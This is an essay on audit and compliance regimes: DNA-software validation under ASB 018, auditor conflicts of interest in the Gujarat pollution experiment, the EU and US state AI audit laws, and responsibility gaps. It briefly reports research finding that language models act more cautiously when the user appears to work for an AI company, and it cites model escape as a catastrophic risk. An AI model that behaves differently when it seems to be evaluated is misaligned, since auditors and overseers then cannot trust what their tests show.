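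In Maryland's audit, the software wrongly suggested that as many as 1.3% of the people who had not contributed to a sample had done so, and that as many as 16% of those who had contributed had not. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected. Because the laboratory had stated no maximum error rate, no result could count as a failure, and without a failure there was no reason to rule out any type of sample.

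None of the five audits used the software's errors to restrict which samples the software could interpret. Some set a range of likelihood ratios, such as 0.001 to 1,000, that the laboratory would report as inconclusive. This screens out weak results but not strong results that are wrong. Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations that had produced errors. One of New York's reports claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors, but the laboratory had not tested this.

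Laboratories must also "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". They can comply by changing the number and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls, without measuring how many more wrong answers a bad estimate produces.

Commenters warned the standard's drafters about this. The AAFS Standards Board's published responses to comments on an early draft include an objection that laboratories could satisfy the standard with studies that were "wholly inadequate". The board called the comment non-actionable because it gave no specifics. Other commenters were specific. One wanted the standard to spell out how laboratories should test wrong estimates of the number of contributors, and the board refused because more detail would be "overly proscriptive". Another asked for guidance on types of sample that a laboratory had not tested, and the board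 answered that this belonged in a protocol for interpreting samples.

One commenter asked the AAFS Standards Board to restore language that based the acceptable amount of variation between runs of the software on precision studies. The board marked the comment as accepted, but the published definition mentions only the range of values to expect, not how much variation is acceptable. In a second round of comments, the board agreed to change "should" to "shall" in the provision on the number of contributors, which made it mandatory to "consider" the issue but required nothing further.

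### How much five reports can show

Jin and colleagues estimate that about 100 audits of STRmix should exist, so the five volunteered reports may not be typical. Their similarities may come from a template that STRmix's developers supply. Three of the audits predate the standard, ASB 018, and only Maryland claims that its audit complies with it. The study therefore cannot show that ASB 018 made audits worse, but it does show that laboratories could meet the standard without changing what they already did.

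Accreditors might read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the researchers also testify regularly as expert witnesses in cases involving this software, which gives them relevant experience but may also influence their judgment.

More seriously, the researchers had to infer the standard's aims. They based their view that "limitations" means boundaries on use partly on AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, which says that such factsheets are not meant to interpret a standard. ASB 018 also requires laboratories to derive their interpretation protocols from internal validation, and some may set limits in those protocols, which the study did not examine. The study also does not measure whether STRmix itself is reliable.

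Records from Texas offer a little evidence about how laboratories respond to the standard. On the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Compliance Form*, one laboratory wrote that it planned no additional validation because its existing validation met all the requirements. The Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* shows another entry with only partial implementation from October 2023 until May 2025. The outstanding provisions concerned documentation. The standard seems to have had some effect where it required something an assessor could look for.

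### Four ways compliance and purpose come apart

The main fault in ASB 018 is that its requirements are vague. The laboratory decides what a word such as "address" means and then reports that it has met the requirement.

A precise rule can still be too narrow. New York City's hiring law gives auditors an exact formula. But Gupta (2025) points out in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems* that its statistics do not account for differences between candidates, such as education. They are therefore weak evidence that a tool is free of bias. The DNA audits that left out analysts' estimates were narrow in another way, because they covered the software but not the people operating it.

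When a measure becomes a target, a laboratory can also meet it without improving its software. Suppose a standard required an overall error rate below 2%, and a laboratory's software made errors on 1% of two-person mixtures and 10% of five-person mixtures. If the laboratory tested 100 of each, the overall rate would be 5.5%, and it would fail. If it tested 900 two-person mixtures and 100 five-person ones, the rate would be 1.9%, and it would pass. A separate limit for each type of sample would prevent this, although the laboratory might then look for the easiest samples within each type.

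An audit can correctly measure a system against the wrong objective, and this failure is the hardest to fix by rewriting the test. The hospital risk algorithm predicted spending well, but the hospital needed to know who was ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen such an objective may certify an unequal policy, a risk they call "bias laundering". Someone makes a political choice about what to predict, developers turn it into a technical target, auditors check the system against that target, and the audit then gives the choice authority in the public's eyes. This can happen without anyone intending it. A welfare-fraud model could have equal error rates for every group and still serve a policy that is too harsh on all of them.

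Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask four questions about any system that makes important decisions:

- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who benefits, and who bears the cost of errors?
- Who can challenge a decision and get it corrected?

They accept that existing audits and assessments are necessary, and would add these questions to them without creating a new regulator. To answer the first question, someone would have had to explain why spending was a good stand-in for illness. But these questions could become as empty as "consider" if naming a committee and listing some alternatives were enough to answer them. An auditor also needs evidence, such as the comparison of patients' health at each risk score that revealed the problem with the hospital algorithm.

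### Why weak compliance persists

In *Besieged by number-crunchers*, a 1994 newspaper article, the accounting scholar Michael Power described how audits had spread through British hospitals, schools and police forces. Governments were handing responsibility to separate agencies but wanted to keep control, and trust in professionals was falling. Audits offered "the comforting illusion" that people could understand and manage things that might be beyond control. They favoured what auditors could count, and people being inspected learned to change their behaviour to fool the system. When audits failed to prevent scandals, such as the collapse of the bank BCCI, the usual response was to demand more auditing.

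In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Power (1999) argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine. An audit becomes a ritual when people take comfort from the fact that it happened, regardless of what it found. The DNA audits were more than rituals because they measured real errors and published many of them. They come closest to Power's description where the auditors described those errors as expected and did not pursue them further.

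Power's theory explains the demand for audits better than it explains how a particular rule becomes ineffective. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds to criticism about what sustains the effects of auditing with a model in which the audit trail itself helps to shape an organisation.

In *Working law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman asks why women and minorities remain under-represented in US companies, especially in senior jobs, when nearly all companies have anti-discrimination policies. Edelman argues that civil rights law is broad and ambiguous, so managers play a large part in deciding what it means in practice. In Edelman's account, judges then come to defer to "symbolic compliance", which *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, a 2019 essay on the book, describes as practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it. Edelman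 calls this process "legal endogeneity" because the organisations that a law regulates help to decide what it means.

ASB 018 developed in a similar order. Laboratories had already settled on ways of testing STRmix when the board published a standard that fitted them, and a judge later treated compliance as a reason to admit evidence. Compliance is also useful to vendors. Cybergenetics (2023), which makes the rival product TrueAllele, published a paragraph-by-paragraph account of how its system meets the standard. But judges do not always defer to compliance, and in the California and New York cases they looked at the limits of the validation and excluded the results.

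In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Ari Waldman (2020) finds the same pattern in privacy law, based on interviews with engineers, privacy staff and vendors' executives, product demonstrations, and industry literature. Waldman argues that "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" are replacing real protection. In *Industry Unbound*, Waldman describes how staff interpret the law for their employers and translate it into technical specifications, which gives a company many chances to choose the less demanding reading. Interviews are good evidence of how this happens, but they can't establish how common it is.

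Weak compliance can also lead to audit washing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, by Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, traces this to inadequate audits or audits without clear standards, which let an organisation "claim credit without doing the work". One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, and Google's suggested perfect compliance even though courts had ruled against the company during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping law.

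Goodman and Trehu also discuss the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned and published in 2020. It is a weaker example of false assurance because the auditors criticised the company for "significant setbacks for civil rights". But Facebook did not have to act on the findings and promised to adopt only some of the proposals. In the DNA case, a laboratory could follow ASB 018 in good faith and still give a court more confidence than its tests support, but calling this "audit washing" would require evidence that the laboratory's use of the software was inadequate.

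### What minimum rules do well

Fixed minimum rules are easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful. An assessor can check whether a laboratory tested 40 five-person mixtures, but experts can disagree about whether it tested "sufficient" mixtures. With fixed rules, a laboratory also knows the requirements before it spends months on testing. Goodman and Trehu point out that common rules make results comparable. If every laboratory had to report error rates for the same types of sample, a defence lawyer could compare Maryland's figures with New York's.

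Without such rules, somebody has to use discretion and may use it badly. A regulator with only a general duty to enforce could excuse a laboratory it relies on or make an example of one that has annoyed it. ASB 018 gave laboratories a great deal of discretion, and they used it to choose small samples and leave out thresholds.

There are good arguments for flexibility too. The AAFS Standards Board declined to set a minimum number of samples partly because a laboratory might test only a few four-person mixtures to decide not to interpret them. Requiring a large set would waste its time. Someone also has to translate general law into working instructions, and *Political Economy and Working Law*, another 2019 essay, argues that managers' influence over the law is not always harmful. Even Power concedes that strict and often very demanding audits are necessary, because without them public bodies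 and businesses tend towards fraud and waste. Power complained that a narrow kind of audit had displaced other forms of accountability.

### Bad rules or badly drafted ones

The ASB 018 study is evidence against the drafting of one standard, and much of what it found could be fixed. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards state who must do each task, the least they must do, and the steps that later requirements depend on. A stronger version of ASB 018 could require four things:

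1. Before testing, the laboratory lists the types of sample it intends to interpret and the highest error rates it will accept for each.
2. Its own analysts estimate the number of contributors during the tests.
3. It justifies the number of samples of each type.
4. It does not use the software on any type that exceeds its limits.

These rules would keep the flexibility that the board wanted. A laboratory that does not interpret four-person mixtures could leave them off its list, and each laboratory would still choose its own error rates. A laboratory that accepted a false negative rate of 16% would have to say so in advance, and a lawyer could ask it to defend that figure in court. People in the field seem to consider minimum requirements possible. A draft of the *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module* from SWGDAM, a US working group on DNA analysis,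 contains them alongside guidance on good practice.

The theories of Edelman and Waldman give reason to doubt that rules will become better drafted by themselves, since the organisations that must follow a rule have an interest in keeping it loose. The board's record of comments is consistent with this, although it contains the board's reasons, not its members' motives. Jin and colleagues suggest bringing in people who will want stricter rules, such as defence lawyers. Those drafting the EU's harmonised standards for AI face the same choice about how much to leave to companies.

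More exact wording would help less with the other failures. It can widen an audit's scope, but it also gives organisations a clearer target, so auditors would still need test samples that the laboratory had not chosen. A laboratory standard also cannot settle how many false matches a criminal court should tolerate, and a fairness metric cannot settle whether a hospital should ration care by cost. Those decisions belong to courts, legislatures and other accountable bodies, and auditors can help by stating plainly which decision they took as given.

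## Who chooses, pays for and checks the auditors

When the law requires a company to get an audit, the company usually picks the auditor, agrees a price and signs the contract. The auditor's customer is then the organisation with the most to lose from a critical report. New York City's hiring law, the EU's rules for large online platforms and a new Illinois law on advanced AI models all work this way.

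### How a paying client affects an audit

A client can narrow an audit's scope through the contract, as OpenAI did when it held outside investigators to seven agreed questions. A client can also choose an auditor on price. An auditor who wants more records and interviews costs more, and may lose the job to a rival who wants fewer.

The client's influence on findings is harder to remove. Many laws forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but these laws protect only the current fee. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years. It will receive this year's $1 million whatever it reports, but a damaging report could cost it the other $4 million.

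Credit ratings provide some evidence that the prospect of future business affects ratings. The company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that compared such an agency with one that investors pay. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

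Supporters of the arrangement answer that auditors depend on their reputations. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But a false report damages an auditor's reputation only if someone discovers it. If nobody checks the reports, auditors may make the most money by being known as lenient.

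An auditor with other sources of income has less to fear from losing its relationship with a developer. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited in three seasons to measure air and water pollution. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed false reports.

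But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

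1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant could not choose another.
2. **Central payment.** A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors' fees depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

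The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. At these plants, auditors were 29 percentage points more likely than back-checkers to report a reading within the legal limit. The gap was especially wide for boiler dust: auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while back-checkers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checkers' readings, which suggests that auditors were making up numbers.

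The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

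About six months after the last audits, the researchers took their own pollution readings at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it seemed to come from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

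The estimate also depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. Limiting the influence of these readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were genuine. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the plants became.

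The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, so that change probably helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because well-paid auditors can still take bribes if nobody back-checks their work, and even with back-checks, plants can look for a lenient auditor unless auditors are assigned at random.

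### How far this applies to machine learning

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. Pollution is unusually easy to back-check, because it has legal limits and a second team can measure it with the same equipment. The impact ratios in New York's hiring audits are nearly as easy to back-check. The city could assign the auditors, charge employers a flat fee, and have another firm recalculate one audit in five from the original records. The recalculation would catch auditors who invented scores or picked favourable records, provided the second firm could get the full set of records.

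Tests of a language model are harder to repeat. Krywko describes research by Transluce, which found that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. They were slightly more cautious with people who appeared to work for AI companies, so two honest auditors could get different results from the same model.

The Gujarat regulator also had a record of acting on evidence. In the year before the study, it cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits, so an honest report could do a plant real harm. New York employers can legally keep using a tool after a bad audit, so more accurate audits would probably change less there.

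Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, and more volunteered than the experiment needed. Random assignment would achieve little in a field with only a few qualified firms, several of which might already work for the audited company or a competitor.

Researchers raised the money for the Gujarat experiment, but a permanent scheme would need a levy on companies or public funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit AI evaluators and fund their work. It argues that safety claims about AI now rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Central funding would resemble the Gujarat arrangement, but the results there give no reason to expect it to work without back-checks.

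### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act uses the client-pays model, requiring every very large online platform or search engine to pay for a yearly audit by a firm it chooses. The Act bars firms that have recently sold the client other services related to the matters under audit, forbids fees that depend on the result, and limits a firm to ten consecutive years with the same client. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, so a ten-year limit probably offers little protection by itself.

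In the first round, whose reports appeared in late 2024, EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Under the Act, an auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to explain how it will make them or justify not making them. The European Commission decides whether a company has broken the law, so a negative opinion is not itself a finding that it has.

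Each platform must assess the "systemic risks" it creates, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, democratic processes and public health, and auditors examine this assessment as part of their work. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) points out that the Act does not specify how to assess these risks. An auditor could confirm that a platform has a documented process for considering how its recommendations affect teenagers without measuring whether the recommendations harm any of them.

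Terzis and colleagues feared that large accounting firms would push audits in this direction. They studied the law, companies' responses to official consultations, and the services that audit firms advertised. They warned that the "standardising grip of traditional auditors" could crush more ambitious methods from research, and that subcontracting and tight timelines could dilute them.

The paper made these predictions before the first audit reports came out. They are plausible, since a firm with many clients and a yearly deadline needs procedures that its staff can repeat, and checking that a document exists is easier to repeat than studying how an algorithm affects people. Large firms, however, have enough staff to examine a company the size of Google every year, which few research groups could do.

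### Three US states write rules for auditors

In 2026 Illinois, California and Virginia all passed laws about outside auditors of AI, but only Illinois requires a company to hire one.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What auditors check** | Whether a developer follows the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure | Internal controls needed to comply with state law, if a company chooses to have an audit | Nothing yet |
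| **Whose standard applies** | Largely the developer's own framework, on topics the state lists | The verifier's proposed methods, subject to state criteria for approving verifiers | Left to a state commission's recommendations |
| **Who sees the report** | The public and state officials, with redactions | The law does not require publication | Not yet decided |
| **When duties begin** | Audits from 1 January 2028 | State agency must set criteria by 1 January 2028 | Possible licensing bill in early 2027 |

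DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0.

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The act concerns catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers incidents such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. An unfair hiring tool or welfare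 model would fall outside it.

Each developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. Every year it must hire an auditor to check its compliance. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. The law has no rules on rotating auditors or having anyone repeat their work.

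The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive the redacted copy, but the law does not clearly entitle them to the full report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years.

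Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

California's SB 813 deals with auditors instead of developers. The law requires a state agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider their expertise and how they manage conflicts of interest, and create procedures for suspending them. The organizations may charge the companies they assess at market rates. The law covers AI systems generally, so a hiring tool could qualify, but it explicitly does not require anyone to have an audit.

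Each approved organisation must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The report does not have to include what its audits found. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court may consider that the company had an audit under an approved standard, but the audit does not settle the case.

An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a tougher one for safety. The software industry group BSA welcomed amendments in August that removed the commission and its standards, though it still considered a separate California scheme premature. Under the final law, verifiers propose their own tests and measures when they apply for approval.

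A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), it also sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition reports that unregistered people and companies may not offer or carry out AI audits. Registration could let the state exclude bad auditors, which New York City has no way to do, but a register does not show whether a particular audit was accurate.

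**Virginia.** HB 797 asks a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. The bill itself places no duties on developers or auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### Safety or consistency?

An Illinois auditor will mainly test whether a developer follows its own framework. The state lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not set the level of danger at which the developer must act.

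A developer's framework might require extra safeguards once a model can complete half the tasks in a test of biological weapons knowledge. If a new model completes 45%, the developer can release it without them. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and report that it complied with its framework. The audit gives independent experts no way to fail the model, even if they think a model is dangerous at 20%. The auditor must recommend improvements where necessary, but the law requires only recommendations that would help the developer comply.

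The developer can also change its promises. If it raises the threshold from 50% to 70%, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. The auditor can check that it did so, but the law does not require anyone to assess whether the justification is sound. Google's privacy assessments had the same weakness, since they measured the company against its own goals.

Still, checking whether a company follows its published safety policy has some value, because outsiders cannot easily tell without an audit. The auditor must also examine the developer's internal controls, which could reveal that staff responsible for safety lack the authority to delay a release. Because the policy is public, critics can compare its thresholds with those of other companies, whereas the laboratories that tested DNA software often published no threshold.

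An auditor testing safety would need to question the framework itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, envisages outside evaluators confirming that a developer's tests effectively measure a model's abilities and risks. In the example, an evaluator might find that the weapons test was too easy to pass or left out the most dangerous tasks. But in the Forum's account, developers still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Checking that judgment independently would require a limit set by someone other than the developer, which is roughly what California dropped from its bill.

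### What outside assessment needs, and who could do it

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, and that assessors might miss the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. It gives New York City's hiring law as an example of rules too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), refers to eight conditions that outside assessment must meet to be effective.

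The new state laws carry some of these risks. The Illinois law does not cover everyday harms such as unfair rejection for a job. In California, an audit may help a company in court, so a company that expects to be sued has a reason to buy one and to choose a lenient verifier. The state's criteria for approving verifiers will have to guard against lenient ones.

Outside assessors can still bring expertise that a company lacks, and they have fewer conflicts of interest than its own staff. But the companion piece notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An independent auditor acting in good faith can therefore still reach a wrong conclusion if the test is poor.

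There may also be too few people to do these audits. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) introduces a column arguing that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". The law refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but Krywko reports that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit of an advanced AI system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) likewise found that the checking of AI systems was fragmented and largely improvised.

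Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Without a specialist in training data, for example, the team could not properly audit the work of the people who chose the data. Illinois lets firms meet its expertise requirement with contractors, so an accounting firm could hire specialists for each audit. This would ease the shortage but create the subcontracting that worried Terzis and colleagues.

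Dario Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would also need qualified people. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators. California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit.

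Embedded evaluators would see more than evaluators who visit once a year, but they might come to identify with the company. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo described auditors getting a desk and a badge, joining staff for drinks on Fridays, and finding it hard to criticise people who had become almost friends.

The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can make auditors more honest, but those auditors spent only about a day at a plant each season. They had less chance to make friends there than an evaluator who works in the same office every day. A state that adopted embedding could limit how long evaluators stay at one company and pay them from a common fund. It could also have a separate team repeat a random sample of their tests, which would require far fewer experts than a second full audit.

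## Who answers when a compliant system causes harm

An honest auditor with a good standard may find that everyone followed the rules and that the system still did serious harm. Take a hospital whose software warns staff of sepsis. The provider tested it as the law required, and the hospital reviews its performance every month, as its policy demands. Then the laboratory starts reporting one blood test more slowly, after giving the notice specified in its contract. The alerts now come too late, and a patient dies before the next monthly review. Critics of compliance-based accountability worry that nobody will answer for this death. Their argument runs as follows:

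1. When someone suffers serious harm, somebody should have to answer for it.
2. Rules give each person and organisation involved a limited set of duties.
3. All of them can meet their duties while their combined actions cause serious harm.
4. Courts, regulators and the public accept that anyone who met their duties has nothing more to answer for.
5. Therefore, in such cases, nobody answers for the harm.

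The EU AI Act gives the provider and the deployer separate lists of tasks, but general duties also apply. A hospital must take reasonable care of its patients whether or not any rule mentions software, and an employer must not discriminate, whichever tool it uses.

Real cases in which everyone complied are hard to find, partly because investigators who look closely usually find that somebody broke a rule. The hospital risk algorithm comes close, because no specific rule seems to have required anyone to check that spending was a good measure of illness. New York's regulators still called the discriminatory results unlawful. The situation in the third premise can happen, but nobody knows how often.

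### Cause, blame and liability

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and mixing them makes the argument look stronger than it is. In the sepsis example, the laboratory is causally responsible for the late alerts because they would have arrived on time without its change. It is morally responsible, meaning it deserves blame, only if its staff knew or should have known what the change would do and could have acted differently. Legal responsibility depends on how the law treats these facts, and it doesn't always require blame. Under strict liability, for example, a company must pay for the harm its defective product causes even if the company was careful.

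These judgements all come after the harm, whereas a clinician assigned to review the alerts has a different kind of responsibility, a duty to prevent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that asking only who must pay overlooks the duties that come with people's roles. It is just as easy to overlook what remains to be done after someone has met such a duty. Even if the clinician carried out every review on time, the patient's family still needs an explanation and perhaps compensation, and somebody still has to fix the alerts.

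### Many hands

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. Many people contribute to a computer system, so it is hard to say whose fault a failure is. Developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer itself, and software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

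Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician would repeat the dose. Programmers, managers and executives had all contributed to the machine, which made it hard to tell who was responsible.

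This supports the claim that harm can come from the combined work of many people. It doesn't show that none of them was at fault, because negligence can be hidden among many contributors as well as spread across them. Patients and their families sued the Therac-25's manufacturer. Auditors can help identify who was at fault. As Diakopoulos describes, audits of how an organisation manages a system can establish who knew what and when. For cases where no one at fault can be identified, Nissenbaum also proposed making the producers of consumer software strictly liable for the harm it causes.

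### Machines that learn

Nissenbaum was writing about software whose behaviour programmers had specified. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn create a deeper problem. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

The instructions for an ordinary product divide control between the manufacturer and the user. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect an explosion.

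Learning machines complicate the division of responsibility between manufacturer and operator. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The building's managers did not choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The system learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible, and that society must deal with this gap in responsibility because it will not give up such machines.

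The argument works best for systems that keep learning on their own after launch, but many of the systems auditors examine do not. For example, the first version of the Epic sepsis model had fixed coefficients, and the hospital risk algorithm went wrong because people chose the wrong thing to predict.

Even in the lift example, the manufacturer controlled whether to sell a system that would make unpredictable mistakes, how to test it and what limits to build in. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warning of the dangers, but treats this as a separate question, although it is often the main one for an auditor. A drug company cannot predict which patients will have a rare reaction, yet people expect it to estimate the risk, warn of it and monitor it. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of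 the paper, which leaves little room for strict liability, under which a company can owe compensation for harm it could not have controlled.

### Blame falls on the nearest person

In practice somebody often gets blamed, but it may be the wrong person. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure despite having little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

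One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. News reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. They gave less attention to the cockpit design, which did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing with the controls, or to the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

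Under its certification rules, the autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilots a specified time to take over. No certificate covered the interaction between the autopilot and the crew, where Elish locates the main causes of the crash. Because the autopilot had met its standard, the crew was the only part of the system left to fault, so compliance helped direct the blame towards the pilots.

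In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months after the crash, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off while the software was driving. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

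Elish studied how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, and did not examine how courts assign liability. The cases are famous accidents, which may attract quick judgements more often than ordinary failures do. Elish also treats the Therac-25 as an exception, because inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault before the press took up the story. Still, the pattern matters for laws that rely on human oversight. If a hospital assigns a nurse to watch the sepsis alerts, and 30 are false for every real one, the nurse may take the blame for a fault in the software or the staffing.

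### Must somebody always answer?

Daniel Tigard denies that learning machines create responsibility gaps. People hold each other responsible in many ways, such as demanding an explanation, expecting an apology or requiring someone to do better, and Tigard argues that these practices are flexible enough to cover new technology. This challenges the fourth premise, because a hospital that followed its policy can still owe the family an account of what happened.

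Peter Königs challenges the first premise by asking why a responsibility gap would matter. He argues that those who worry about such gaps have not said clearly when they occur or what harm they do. If an insurance fund pays the victim and engineers fix the fault, it is not obvious that anyone must also take the blame.

John Danaher also disputes the first premise, and even argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option wrongs someone, and making them is a heavy burden. Deciding which of two equally sick patients gets the last intensive care bed might be an example. Danaher suggests that letting a machine make some of these choices could spare people that burden, but only if society accepts that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

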